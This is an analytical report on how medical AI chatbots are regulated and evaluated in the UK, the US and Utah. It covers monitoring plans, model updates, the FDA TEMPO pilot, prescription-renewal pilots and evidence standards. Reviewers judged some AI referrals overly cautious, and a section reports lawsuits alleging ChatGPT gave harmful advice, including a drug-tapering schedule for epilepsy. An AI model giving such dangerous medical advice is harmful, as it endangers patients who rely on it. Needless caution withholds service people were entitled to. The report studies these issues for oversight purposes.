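In 2023, the UK's MHRA considered a general-purpose language model unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but likely to be one if someone develops or adapts it for a medical purpose. A health feature that a company builds on top of a general chatbot is harder to classify.

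Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on an older European directive that has no equivalent of Rule 11. Much software that informs patients can therefore be class I, which means the maker registers it and declares that it complies. Babylon's symptom checker was in this class, so no independent body had to examine the evidence for its advice about chest pain before the public used it.

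The MHRA has planned since 2022 to move more of this software into higher risk classes. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. For now, the same triage chatbot could need a clinical investigation and review by a notified body in France, but only the maker's own declaration in England. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, and Great Britain also accepts many devices certified in the EU.

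The developer of a product that complies with device law may still have to convince the National Health Service that it is worth using. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the service on treatments and technology, publishes an evidence standards framework that sorts digital products into three tiers by purpose. Tier A covers products that save staff time or money without directly affecting patients' health. Tier B covers those that help people communicate, keep health diaries or understand a condition. Tier C covers those that diagnose, treat or guide the management of a condition.

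Most general health information would therefore be in tier B, while triage, diagnosis and treatment advice would be in tier C, where NICE asks for the most evidence. NICE says developers of tier C products should show that the product is effective compared with current UK care, show that its claimed benefits also appear in everyday use, and estimate its costs and savings. This evidence is more directly related to whether patients end up better off than anything a class I declaration requires.

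The NICE framework helps the health service decide what to buy, but it is not law, and a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public can ignore it.

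## Monitoring, model updates and release before the evidence is complete

Even a company that met all of NICE's requirements would release its chatbot with gaps in the evidence. Trials are too small to reveal rare harms, and the model may change before the results appear. Monitoring after release can fill some of these gaps. The FDA and the state of Utah have gone further by letting some companies offer a product first and collect much of the evidence from the patients who use it.

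### A monitoring plan

Suppose the invented triage chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month. Of these, 2,000 concern an emergency, and the chatbot misses 5% of them, or 100 a month. The developer needs a plan for detecting a rise in that number.

The plan starts with a fixed set of hidden test cases. The developer runs them several times on every new version before release, and every week in case a supplier has changed the model without notice. This can catch a new fault before it reaches a patient, but only for complaints in the set. Real incidents should go into a separate set, so that scores on the original cases stay comparable.

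Independent clinicians then review a random sample of real conversations, deciding where and how soon each person should seek care before they see the chatbot's advice. In a sample of 500, they would expect about ten emergencies and have a 39% chance of seeing at least one that the chatbot missed. They could find more missed emergencies by also reviewing conversations in which someone mentioned a warning sign, such as chest pain, and the chatbot advised staying at home. But clinicians can judge only what the user typed, so they may approve the chatbot's advice to someone with meningitis who never mentioned a stiff neck.

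Hospital records can reveal some of those cases. With users' consent, the developer can check who visited an emergency department, went into hospital or died within a week of a conversation. This check misses anonymous users, people treated outside the linked hospitals and people who stayed at home and slowly got better. It also produces false leads, because a user the chatbot correctly told to rest with a cold may have an unrelated stroke four days later. A clinician has to read each transcript to tell which leads are real.

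Incident reports from users and doctors arrive sooner, but few people send them. If the model misses 100 emergencies a month and one in 20 leads to a report, the developer gets about five reports a month. Suppose the developer investigates after any month with ten or more reports. About 3% of normal months would trigger a false alarm. If an update doubled the missed emergencies to 200 a month, there would still be a 46% chance that the first month's reports were too few to trigger an investigation.

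The largest gap in monitoring is patients who never report back. Someone whom the chatbot wrongly reassured may not know the advice was wrong, may blame the illness, or may have died. Sending everyone a follow-up message gives a reliable estimate of harm only if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people told to stay at home reply, and three of them were hospitalized, which is 0.5%. If 5% of the 400 who didn't reply were also hospitalized, the true rate is 2.3%. Telephoning a random 80 of those 400, and checking records for any who still can't be reached, would show whether they were hospitalized more often than the people who replied.

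The developer should also write down, before release, what would make it withdraw the product and who has the authority to do so. For example:

- Return to the previous version if a new one misses an emergency that the old one caught in every run.
- Stop advising on a complaint after one confirmed death or serious injury in which the advice contradicted guidelines, and send those users to the nurse line until clinicians have reviewed the case.
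- Suspend triage altogether if follow-up falls below a set share of users.

Without the last rule, a company could avoid bad results by collecting less data. Even good rules cover only the harms that someone anticipated.

### Why updates are a problem of evidence

A study provides evidence only for the version of a product it tested. The Tessa case showed what can happen when a supplier adds features to a product that did well in a trial. For devices built on language models, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three sources of change that concern the FDA: the device maker's own updates, gradual evolution of the model, and updates by the company that supplies the foundation model. A device maker can usually stay on a fixed version for a while, but suppliers eventually retire old models, and the maker then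 has to switch.

Old test data are also less useful for a chatbot than for software that reads scans. A developer can run last year's X-rays through this year's program. Giese, a partner at the consultancy Innolitics, points out in *Early Lessons on What It Takes...* (2026) that a new conversational model may reply differently, which changes what the user says next, so developers cannot test it by replaying old conversations. A major update may therefore need new data from people.

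In the United States, a maker can ask the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each intended change, the tests and pass marks for it, and the risks it might bring. If a change stays within the plan and passes its tests, the maker can release it without a new application. UpDoc, for example, has six pre-approved changes.

This works well for adding a new brand of insulin, but less well for switching to a foundation model that does not exist yet, because nobody can describe how it will differ. According to Digital Health Insights, one of the FDA's open questions is what to do when a maker can't fully specify future changes during testing. A plan could still specify the tests a replacement model must pass, including tests with users.

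Limbic, which makes a therapy product described below, built such a replacement into its research. It tested four foundation models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3), both alone and inside its own software, which checks each message and each draft reply. According to Giese, the models varied in quality on their own but performed similarly inside the software. This is good evidence that the software can keep quality similar when the model changes, though it doesn't guarantee the same result with a model that wasn't tested.

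To decide which evaluations to repeat after a change, a developer can ask which of the steps between a correct answer and a healthier patient it could affect. The table shows how this works for the triage chatbot.

| Change | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One guideline updated, or a wrong telephone number corrected | Re-run the test set | Users get the same kind of reply, but the edit may cause a fault elsewhere |
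| Supplier's minor update to the same model | Re-run the test set, then review extra conversations for a few weeks | Small changes can affect complaints outside the set |
| New foundation model | Test set and new user testing | It may ask different questions or sound more confident |
| Shorter replies, or speech instead of typing | New user testing | People may describe or understand less, even if the medical content is the same |
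| New language | Test set in that language, and testing with its speakers | Both the model and its users may make different mistakes |
| Access to medical records | User testing, then a supervised study | Old or irrelevant results may mislead the model |
| Advice to start or stop medicines | New trial | The advice can now injure people directly |
| No clinician checking the replies | New trial, unless errors are minor and easy to reverse | The earlier evidence was about the chatbot and the clinician together |

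Deciding which row an update belongs in takes judgement, and several small updates can add up to a large one. The developer should therefore compare each new version with both the version it replaces and the last version that people tested.

### TEMPO and Limbic's therapy by telephone

TEMPO, an FDA pilot, lets selected companies offer a digital device before the agency has authorised it. In return, the companies collect patient data and are expected to apply for authorisation later. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* limits the pilot to four areas: early metabolic and heart risks such as high blood pressure, established conditions such as diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain, and depression or anxiety. The agency expects to admit up to about ten companies in each area.

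The device must be part of outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, and must not pose a potential for serious risk. The FDA asks applicants for data showing adequate safety and a "reasonable expectation" of benefit, along with performance goals for patient outcomes, a statistical plan and regular reports, for example every six months. The arrangement covers only patients in ACCESS, a Medicare programme that, according to MedTech Dive, rewards providers for improving outcomes. The FDA may also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, but Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* notes that providers must obtain enhanced consent that tells patients about the device's status.

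The FDA had admitted four companies to the pilot by 21 August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Of the four companies' products, Limbic's Unpacked is the closest to a health chatbot. Medicare patients with depression or anxiety talk by telephone to an AI voice agent, which delivers cognitive behavioural therapy in scheduled 20-minute sessions and is available for check-ins at any hour. Clinicians employed by Limbic supervise every patient, review sessions and can take over. Unpacked is not for people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder, or for frail people over 80.

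Giese describes the main study behind it, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 227 volunteers with complaints such as low mood or worry to one session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's software. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. On a standard scale of therapists' competence, the model in Limbic's software averaged 4.5 and the model alone averaged 3.2. About three-quarters of the AI-led sessions scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of human-led sessions.

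These results show that the product can conduct a competent session, but not that patients recover, since each volunteer had one session and the raters judged only transcripts. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for these uses. Giese is therefore right only in a limited sense that the FDA, by admitting Unpacked, has agreed that there is enough clinical evidence to put it on the market.

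Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of its existing products. Clinicians could not rate them all, so the researchers used a language model that they had first checked against the clinicians' ratings from the trial. Clinicians also scored 128 of the transcripts. Most companies with many users will probably need a similar method, but it only measures the quality of more sessions and adds no evidence about patients' health.

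The detector that flags messages about suicide or abuse had a published F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct, so anyone monitoring such a product can't tell from the score which error is more common. A score of 0.69 could mean that the detector catches 95% of risky messages and 54% of its alerts are correct, or that it catches only 54% of risky messages and 95% of its alerts are correct. Excluding people who have suicidal thoughts at the start doesn't remove the risk of missed messages, because such thoughts can begin during treatment.

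### What monitoring can show without a comparison group

No results from Unpacked's Medicare patients appear to be public yet. Suppose they show that the average depression score fell from 16 to 11 after 12 weeks. People tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. If the average for similar patients without the product would have fallen to 12, the product improved scores by one point instead of five. If it would have fallen to 10, the product slowed recovery. Data on the product's users alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

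Monitoring is much better at finding faults that are visible in the conversation, such as a wrong dose or a missed mention of chest pain, than faults that are not. It can also show how many people stop using a product and whether errors jump after an update. But a rise in hospital admissions after an update may only mean that flu season has started. A developer can account for this cheaply by giving the new version to a random half of users for a few weeks and comparing the two halves.

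This limits the trade-off the FDA raised in its August 2026 discussion paper. The agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if, after release, companies periodically re-ran benchmarks, had clinicians review samples and watched for declining performance. Innolitics had already argued for such a trade-off. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed some questions about effectiveness to be settled with later data, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

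Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards is reasonable for rare faults, because no affordable study before release would find an error that occurs once in 30,000 conversations. The case for it is much weaker when the missing evidence is about benefit to patients, unless the company also arranges a comparison group. This approach also depends on someone being able to act on bad results. Giese expects the FDA to require monitoring routinely but finds it unclear how the agency would enforce it. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the agency to rely heavily on the companies to report changes.

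### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has tried a different approach, in which physicians check every decision at first and then progressively fewer. In January 2026 the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions, as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy terms, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

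Healthesystems describes the contract's three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews renewals before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, there is only a monthly review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company samples 10% of cases. With a 10% sample, nine out of ten bad renewals would go unreviewed.

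The state published results from the first five months in May. Out of every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| Decision by the AI | Requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | First reviewer agreed in 655 (91%) and wanted more information in 65 |
| Pass to a physician | 280 | Reviewer agreed in 193 (69%) and found the other 87 overly cautious |

At least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of the proposed renewals, and neither agreed in about 22 of every 1,000 requests. The 97% figure is too high because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review.

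Physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook what it had failed to collect. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) objected that the system can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

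About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential weaknesses, which the office considered unlikely to harm ordinary users. If someone checked on all 250 patients in the first phase and found no serious harm, the upper bound on the risk would still be 1.2%.

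The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. So when physicians stop checking each renewal in advance, no one will yet know whether the service helps patients take their medicines. Utah could learn more by randomly assigning requests to either the AI or the usual renewal process, then comparing missed doses and emergency visits between the two groups.

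The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard of the pilot agreement only after it was made, and asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the two sides later formed a working group. Michelle Mello of Stanford, cited in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor greatly changes a tool after it has been accepted and the changes receive less scrutiny than the original did.

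Utah has since moved beyond renewals to initial prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a year-long pilot in which Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels to adults. A physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, reviews the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after they are issued, and then reviews a weekly sample. The system chooses only from pre-approved treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. Reviewing prescriptions after they are issued is more acceptable here than for chest pain, because using the wrong cream for a day seldom does lasting damage.

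Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. As with Watson for Oncology, this agreement doesn't show that patients improved. The state announced outside evaluators for the programme on the same day as this pilot (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

These pilots may still conflict with federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not the FDA's. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewals.

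### What the lawsuits allege

Public chatbots have no staged review, and some alleged injuries have become public only through lawsuits. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive.

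CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a lawsuit by David Rosenthal of Washington state, who says ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses before he went into hospital with mental health problems. The pastor and the parents also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

These are allegations, and a court would have to decide whether the advice caused the injuries. Three suits can't show how often such harm occurs among hundreds of millions of users, but developers can draw test cases from them. Two of the suits concern medicines, which triage benchmarks largely leave out. A developer could test today whether its chatbot will write a tapering schedule for an epilepsy drug.

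### The dispute over early release

Supporters of early release point out that about a third of American adults already ask general chatbots about their health, and that many don't see a doctor afterwards. If regulators hold back a specialised product, they argue, some of its intended users will ask ChatGPT instead. This is a good argument for releasing a product that is safer than ChatGPT, but the company first has to show that its product is safer. A randomised test in which people act out medical cases could show this in weeks.

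Delaying release can also lead to deaths. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projected US shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036 and an average wait of about 26 days for a new patient's appointment in large cities. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Pavelle's figures include people who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal doesn't help them. Nobody has yet shown how many of these deaths an AI service would prevent.

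Opponents reply that harms are hard to see, products are hard to withdraw and early users bear the risk. Doctors used computer-aided mammography for years after evidence against it appeared, and more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model three years after its replacement came out. Software can be withdrawn quickly, as Tessa was, but Tessa's fault was obvious from a few messages, whereas a small rise in missed heart attacks would not be. The people most likely to rely on a new chatbot are also those without a doctor who might catch its mistakes.

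Much of the disagreement is about how long a harmful product would stay in use. Suppose a trial takes a year, and a tool has a 75% chance of preventing 500 serious injuries a year and a 25% chance of causing 500. Releasing it now would prevent an expected 375 injuries during the year of the trial (0.75 × 500). The chance that it is harmful adds an expected 125 injuries for each year before a harmful tool is withdrawn (0.25 × 500). Early release therefore does more good than harm only if a harmful tool would be withdrawn within three years.

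Good monitoring shortens the time it takes to detect harm, but without a comparison group it may never reveal the harm. Early release is easier to defend if the company starts a randomised comparison on the first day, while some patients are still without the product. Once everyone has it, few people will agree to go without it for a trial, so the trial may never happen.

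## How much evidence each kind of advice should need

Researchers who want more evidence before a chatbot is released disagree about what kind. Some would evaluate it like a new drug, some would evaluate it like a new doctor, and others would first test whether ordinary people can use it safely.

### The main proposals

A drug company normally has to show in randomised trials that its product helps patients with a named disease. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, comes close to asking the same of medical AI. He points out that the norm in medicine is several good randomised trials of a treatment, and argues that benchmarks can filter out very bad tools but can't identify good ones. The comparison with drugs is weakest on scope, because a trial of a blood-pressure drug covers one use, while people ask a general chatbot about all kinds of diseases. A strict drug standard would require a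 separate trial for each use, or one trial so broad that benefit in one use could hide harm in another.

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Adam Mahdi, senior author of the Oxford trial, also compares the testing that chatbots need with drug trials. In the trial paper itself, Bean and colleagues recommend a less demanding step, which is for developers to test chatbots with members of the public before any release in healthcare. Testing would start with written scenarios and could become more realistic once chatbots succeed at those. Scenario tests measure what people decide, not whether their health improves, so they are closer to a drug's early trials than to the ones that lead to approval.

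Jenna Wiens, who studied Epic's sepsis model, and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto want more evidence about health outcomes. According to *Viewpoint* in Becker's Hospital Review, their April 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* calls for more randomised trials, other prospective studies, measures that matter to patients, and monitoring after release. Dose of AI (2026), a newsletter, describes the article more narrowly, as a demand for randomised trials instead of accuracy scores.

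Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 that AI systems be licensed much as US states license doctors. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a system would have to pass national exams and work under supervision in accredited centres before it received a licence for specified functions and patients. Its developer would retest it on updated benchmarks every year, and a board could demand fixes or withdraw the licence.

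Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI how it would work at a rural health centre that has lost its physicians. The AI would have to score at least the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. Clinicians would then review its work on a set number of patients. If it did well, it would receive a licence for one or two years to take histories and recommend next steps in that setting, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

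Leading models would probably pass the exams easily, and in the Oxford trial exam scores were a poor guide to how people fared with a model. Nearly all the protection would therefore come from the supervised period, so the number of patients in it matters a great deal. Even if none of 1,000 patients were harmed, the rule of three means the true harm rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

Bakul Patel, who works for Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard propose a looser version (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). They also want exams, supervised practice and recertification, but leave open whether the FDA or a new public-private board should be in charge. They correctly argue that nobody could evaluate every possible exchange with a language model before release, but that is a reason to choose test cases well, not to accept fewer of them.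 The FDA's August discussion paper takes up the same idea and would adapt it to device law (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

In *Nature Medicine* (2025), Oscar Freyer and colleagues treat doctor-like qualification as a long-term option. For the next few years, they prefer voluntary routes in which regulators rely more on data from real use, according to TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025). Regulators could move a product back to the ordinary device rules in cases of misconduct. This approach requires less evidence before release, so it depends heavily on monitoring, which can't show benefit without a comparison group.

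The table applies each proposal to ChatGPT's health feature.

| Proposal | What OpenAI would have needed | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials, as for a drug | Trials in which people offered the feature ended up healthier than people using their usual sources | None |
| User testing (Bean and colleagues) | A study of the public using the current version on acted cases, then more realistic tests | The Oxford trial, with a much older model |
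| Outcome research (Wiens and Goldenberg) | No fixed minimum, but prospective studies of patients' health and continued monitoring | None on users' health |
| Licensing (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel) | Exam scores at the human median, then supervised work with patients, for a stated scope | High exam scores, but no supervised study |
| Adaptive route (Freyer and colleagues) | Less evidence in advance, and data from real use shared with regulators | Usage figures, but no health outcomes |

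Licensing might not apply to ChatGPT. The plan covers AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case, according to the opening reproduced in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). OpenAI says its product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that ChatGPT Health in effect diagnoses people from their symptoms and refers them for care, and that the FDA should act against it as an unregulated device. A licensing law would also have to settle whether it covers such products, or companies could avoid it with a disclaimer.

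Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah are closer to what the licensing plans describe, because their scope is narrow and physicians check fewer decisions over time. An opinion article published by Penn LDI (2026) describes the medical board's clash with the state as avoidable and attributes it to the lack of a suitable federal framework. A federal licence might have prevented the clash, but it would not necessarily have shown whether patients take their medicines more reliably, which is the main gap in the evidence. Neither exams nor reviews of individual decisions measure that.

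### The charge of a double standard

States license doctors without requiring trials to show that their patients live longer, and anyone can use a search engine that no regulator has tested, so it can seem unfair to require more evidence for a chatbot. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI will inevitably make mistakes, just as doctors do. A developer should not have to show that its product never errs, since no doctor could meet that standard.

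Doctors who pass a licensing exam have also completed a degree and supervised work with patients, so a good score tends to go with skills that the exam doesn't test. In 2014 John Norcini and colleagues found that foreign-trained doctors in Pennsylvania with higher US licensing scores had lower death rates among their heart patients. Nobody has shown a similar link for language models, whose skills can be very uneven. In a test of 21 models on 29 written cases, described in Medical Economics, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

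An article in BMJ Future Health (2026) goes further, arguing that language models lack the reasoning a doctor uses to decide which parts of a patient's story matter. AMIE's consultations with actors and clinic patients suggest that this claim is too strong. The article also attributes the Oxford trial's 43% rate of correct decisions to the chatbots, but that was the rate among all participants, including those who had no chatbot. Differences in training are a good reason to reject exam scores as sufficient evidence, but a developer can test the other skills directly without a trial of patient outcomes.

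Doctors are also accountable in ways that software is not. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, points out that no software holds a medical licence or takes on a professional's ethical duties, and accuses AI health companies of trying to avoid the liability that clinicians face. Suits such as the Florida pastor's may soon clarify some of this, and lawmakers could also narrow the difference. Bressman and colleagues propose a public database of disciplined models and would make developers liable for functions that run with more autonomy. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful and injured people a chance of compensation, but it can't show whether advice works, and people whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may never learn that they had grounds to sue.

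A popular chatbot also reaches far more people than any doctor. Chevon Rariy, an FDA adviser, warns in Craven's article that poorly designed AI may amplify existing inequities "at scale". A doctor who has 4,000 consultations a year and makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 would make four such errors a year. A chatbot with the same error rate that answers 300 million health questions a week would make 300,000 a week. However, doctors with that error rate would make the same number of errors if they answered all those questions.

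Serving more people therefore doesn't make the advice worse for the person who asks, but it makes evidence much cheaper per user. A $30 million trial (an invented figure) would cost 10 cents for each of 300 million users. An outcome trial is nearly impossible for a single doctor. Detecting a half-percentage-point fall in treatment failure requires 10,800 patients in each group, and seeing that many would take the doctor nearly three years. This difference is the best justification for requiring more evidence from a popular chatbot than from a doctor, though it is a much weaker justification when a small company's tool serves only two clinics.

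One chatbot's errors are also more alike than those of many doctors. If two doctors each miss 5% of heart attacks with unusual symptoms, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of them. A second opinion from the same chatbot may add very little, and one from another company's chatbot may not help either. On the version of the asthma case that gave only symptoms, most of the six models Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested made the same mistake as ChatGPT Health.

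Doctors share blind spots too, since they learn from the same textbooks. Chatbots also don't always give the same answer. In the Oxford trial, they gave conflicting advice about a brain haemorrhage. A shared error can also be easier to fix, because one update may correct it for everyone. Correlated errors are therefore a stronger reason for large sets of hidden test cases, gradual release and fast withdrawal than for outcome trials.

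A given piece of medical advice should require the same evidence whether a chatbot or a search engine gives it. A traditional search engine lists pages and leaves the choice to the reader, while a chatbot tells one person what to do. But AI-written answers in search results blur that difference, and neither chatbots nor search engines had a clear advantage for triage in the Oxford trial. A search company that shows someone with chest pain a personal recommendation should have to test it as a chatbot developer would.

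### Evidence by kind of advice

How much evidence a tool needs depends on what harm a wrong answer can do, whether anyone is likely to catch it in time, and which steps between the answer and better health are still uncertain. The table combines research and proposals on medical advice from software, and no regulator has adopted it. The first four evidence columns show what a developer should have before public release.

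| Kind of advice | Model alone | User tests | Supervised use | Randomised trial | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Yes: factual errors are cheap to find | Yes: people can misread a correct explanation | Usually no: most errors do little immediate harm | No, unless the maker claims better health | Yes: users drift into asking for other kinds of advice |
| Triage | Yes, with many different emergencies: one miss can kill | Yes: users leave out symptoms or ignore the advice | Yes, following up people told to stay at home: acted cases lack real symptoms and fear | Of the care people seek, yes. Of deaths, no, if the tool matches a proven service: treatment already has evidence | Yes, with hospital records: misses are rare and often invisible |
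| Diagnosis | Yes, including questions and alternatives: the first guess may be wrong | Yes: users choose poorly among suggestions | Yes: the true diagnosis may emerge weeks later | Yes, if it finds milder or earlier cases: treating them may not help | Yes, for months: a delayed cancer diagnosis shows up late |
| Treatment changes | Yes: thousands of doses and interactions are easy to check | Yes: a misreported fact can become a wrong dose | Yes: a clinician can stop a dangerous change | Yes, unless the tool applies a rule that trials have already tested | Yes: side effects may be rare or slow |

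A product that gives several kinds of advice should meet the requirements in every row that applies, which favours narrow products. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* similarly argues that benchmarks are easier to develop for a narrow task, because it is clearer what to measure. The paper also recommends prospective, blinded trials. Patients will usually know whether they are using a chatbot, but the clinicians who judge their outcomes do not have to know.

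Requiring trials for treatment changes is realistic. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviews 54 randomised trials of health AI, of which 40 reported a benefit on their main measure. Conversational tools had the most consistent results, particularly in helping people take their medicines and manage long-term illness. But several of the benefits were in intermediate measures or engagement with the tool, so the review doesn't show that patients became healthier in all 40 trials.

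Supervised use is the most disputed column in the table. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises law professor Nicholson Price's argument that oversight already relies too much on clinicians who check each recommendation. According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and three co-authors claim in *JAMA* that once AI alone consistently outperforms doctors, doctors who correct it are likely to make care worse. Emanuel also co-wrote the licensing plan, which includes a supervised period. The two positions are compatible if supervision is a temporary way to measure errors, as it is in the table. For low-risk complaints, researchers could test the *JAMA* claim by randomly assigning cases to supervisors who can overrule the AI or to supervisors who can only record that they disagree.

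### A chatbot that explains laboratory results

Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham told Medical Economics that AI is acceptable for low-risk tasks such as patient-friendly explanations. A chatbot that explains blood tests mostly belongs in the first row, and the lack of a user test would block its release, because a correct explanation can still leave readers falsely reassured or needlessly frightened. The developer could randomly assign 350 people to receive the chatbot's explanation and 350 to receive the laboratory's usual printout, then ask them what the result means and what they would do next. A test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 60% to 70%.

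Explaining a test result can amount to triage when the result is dangerous. A potassium level of 6.8 mmol/L can stop the heart, so someone who asks what it means needs care at once. The developer can add a fixed rule that shows an urgent instruction whenever a value passes the laboratory's danger limit, and test whether readers notice the instruction. Without the rule, the product would have to meet the requirements for triage.

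Less evidence would be needed if the chatbot explained only results that a clinician had already reviewed, and if people in the user test still followed the clinician's plan after reading the explanation. The developer could then extend the chatbot to similar blood tests after checking only that its explanations were factually correct.

### A public triage chatbot

A triage chatbot should not be released to the public until the version people will get has been tested with users. No such test appears to exist for a 2026 model, so no benchmark score should currently be enough to market a public triage chatbot. If people did well with the chatbot on acted emergencies, the developer would then test it with real patients, with clinicians supervising and researchers following up everyone told to stay at home.

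If a chatbot's users went to hospital for at least as many emergencies as callers to a nurse telephone line did, with no more needless visits, the chatbot would be sending the same patients to treatments that already work, so its developer would not need a trial that counts deaths. If the chatbot did worse than the nurses, the developer would have to show that most of its users could not have reached a nurse.

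### A tool that adjusts insulin

For insulin, the evidence needed depends on whether the language model chooses the dose. UpDoc's model does not, as Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* confirms, so a tool of this kind can rely partly on earlier trials of the same dosing rule. But it should not be released until someone has measured how often errors occur in the facts that pass from the patient to the algorithm.

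Suppose the developer checks 3,000 spoken glucose readings and finds no dangerous mistakes. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, if 10,000 patients each gave one spoken reading a day, there would be about ten dangerous mistakes a day. The tool should therefore repeat each number back and ask the patient to confirm it, and the developer should test whether patients notice when the number is wrong.

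UpDoc can also receive readings directly from a Bluetooth glucose meter or a continuous monitor, according to the FDA. If a test showed that these readings always arrived intact, the developer would need much less evidence about misheard numbers. It would still need to test how patients report meals, symptoms and missed doses.

If the language model chose the dose itself, it would still need a randomised trial that measured long-term blood sugar and counted dangerous drops in it. A developer could avoid much of that trial by replacing the model's choice with a dosing rule that trials had already tested.

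### When the alternative is no care

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people have an emergency. If they decide alone, 680 go to hospital. With the chatbot, 800 go, and with a nurse line, 940. The chatbot therefore sends 120 more people to hospital where the alternative is no advice, but 140 fewer where people would have called a nurse. If a share *x* of its users would otherwise have called the nurse line, the change per 1,000 emergencies is:

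120 × (1 − x) − 140 × x = 120 − 260x

The chatbot gets more emergencies to hospital overall only if *x* is below about 46%. The same product could be worth releasing in a district without a nurse line and harmful in one that has it. A developer could reduce the harm by sending users to the nurse line where one exists.

Even where there is no other advice, the net gain of 120 can include people whom the chatbot harmed. It might persuade 160 people who would have stayed at home to go to hospital, and reassure 40 who would have gone. Researchers can estimate both numbers by asking people before and after the conversation what they would do. A shortage of doctors is a good reason to accept a lower pass mark, but the user test is still needed to show whether the chatbot sends more people to hospital than it keeps away. The advice also helps only if users can reach and afford a hospital.

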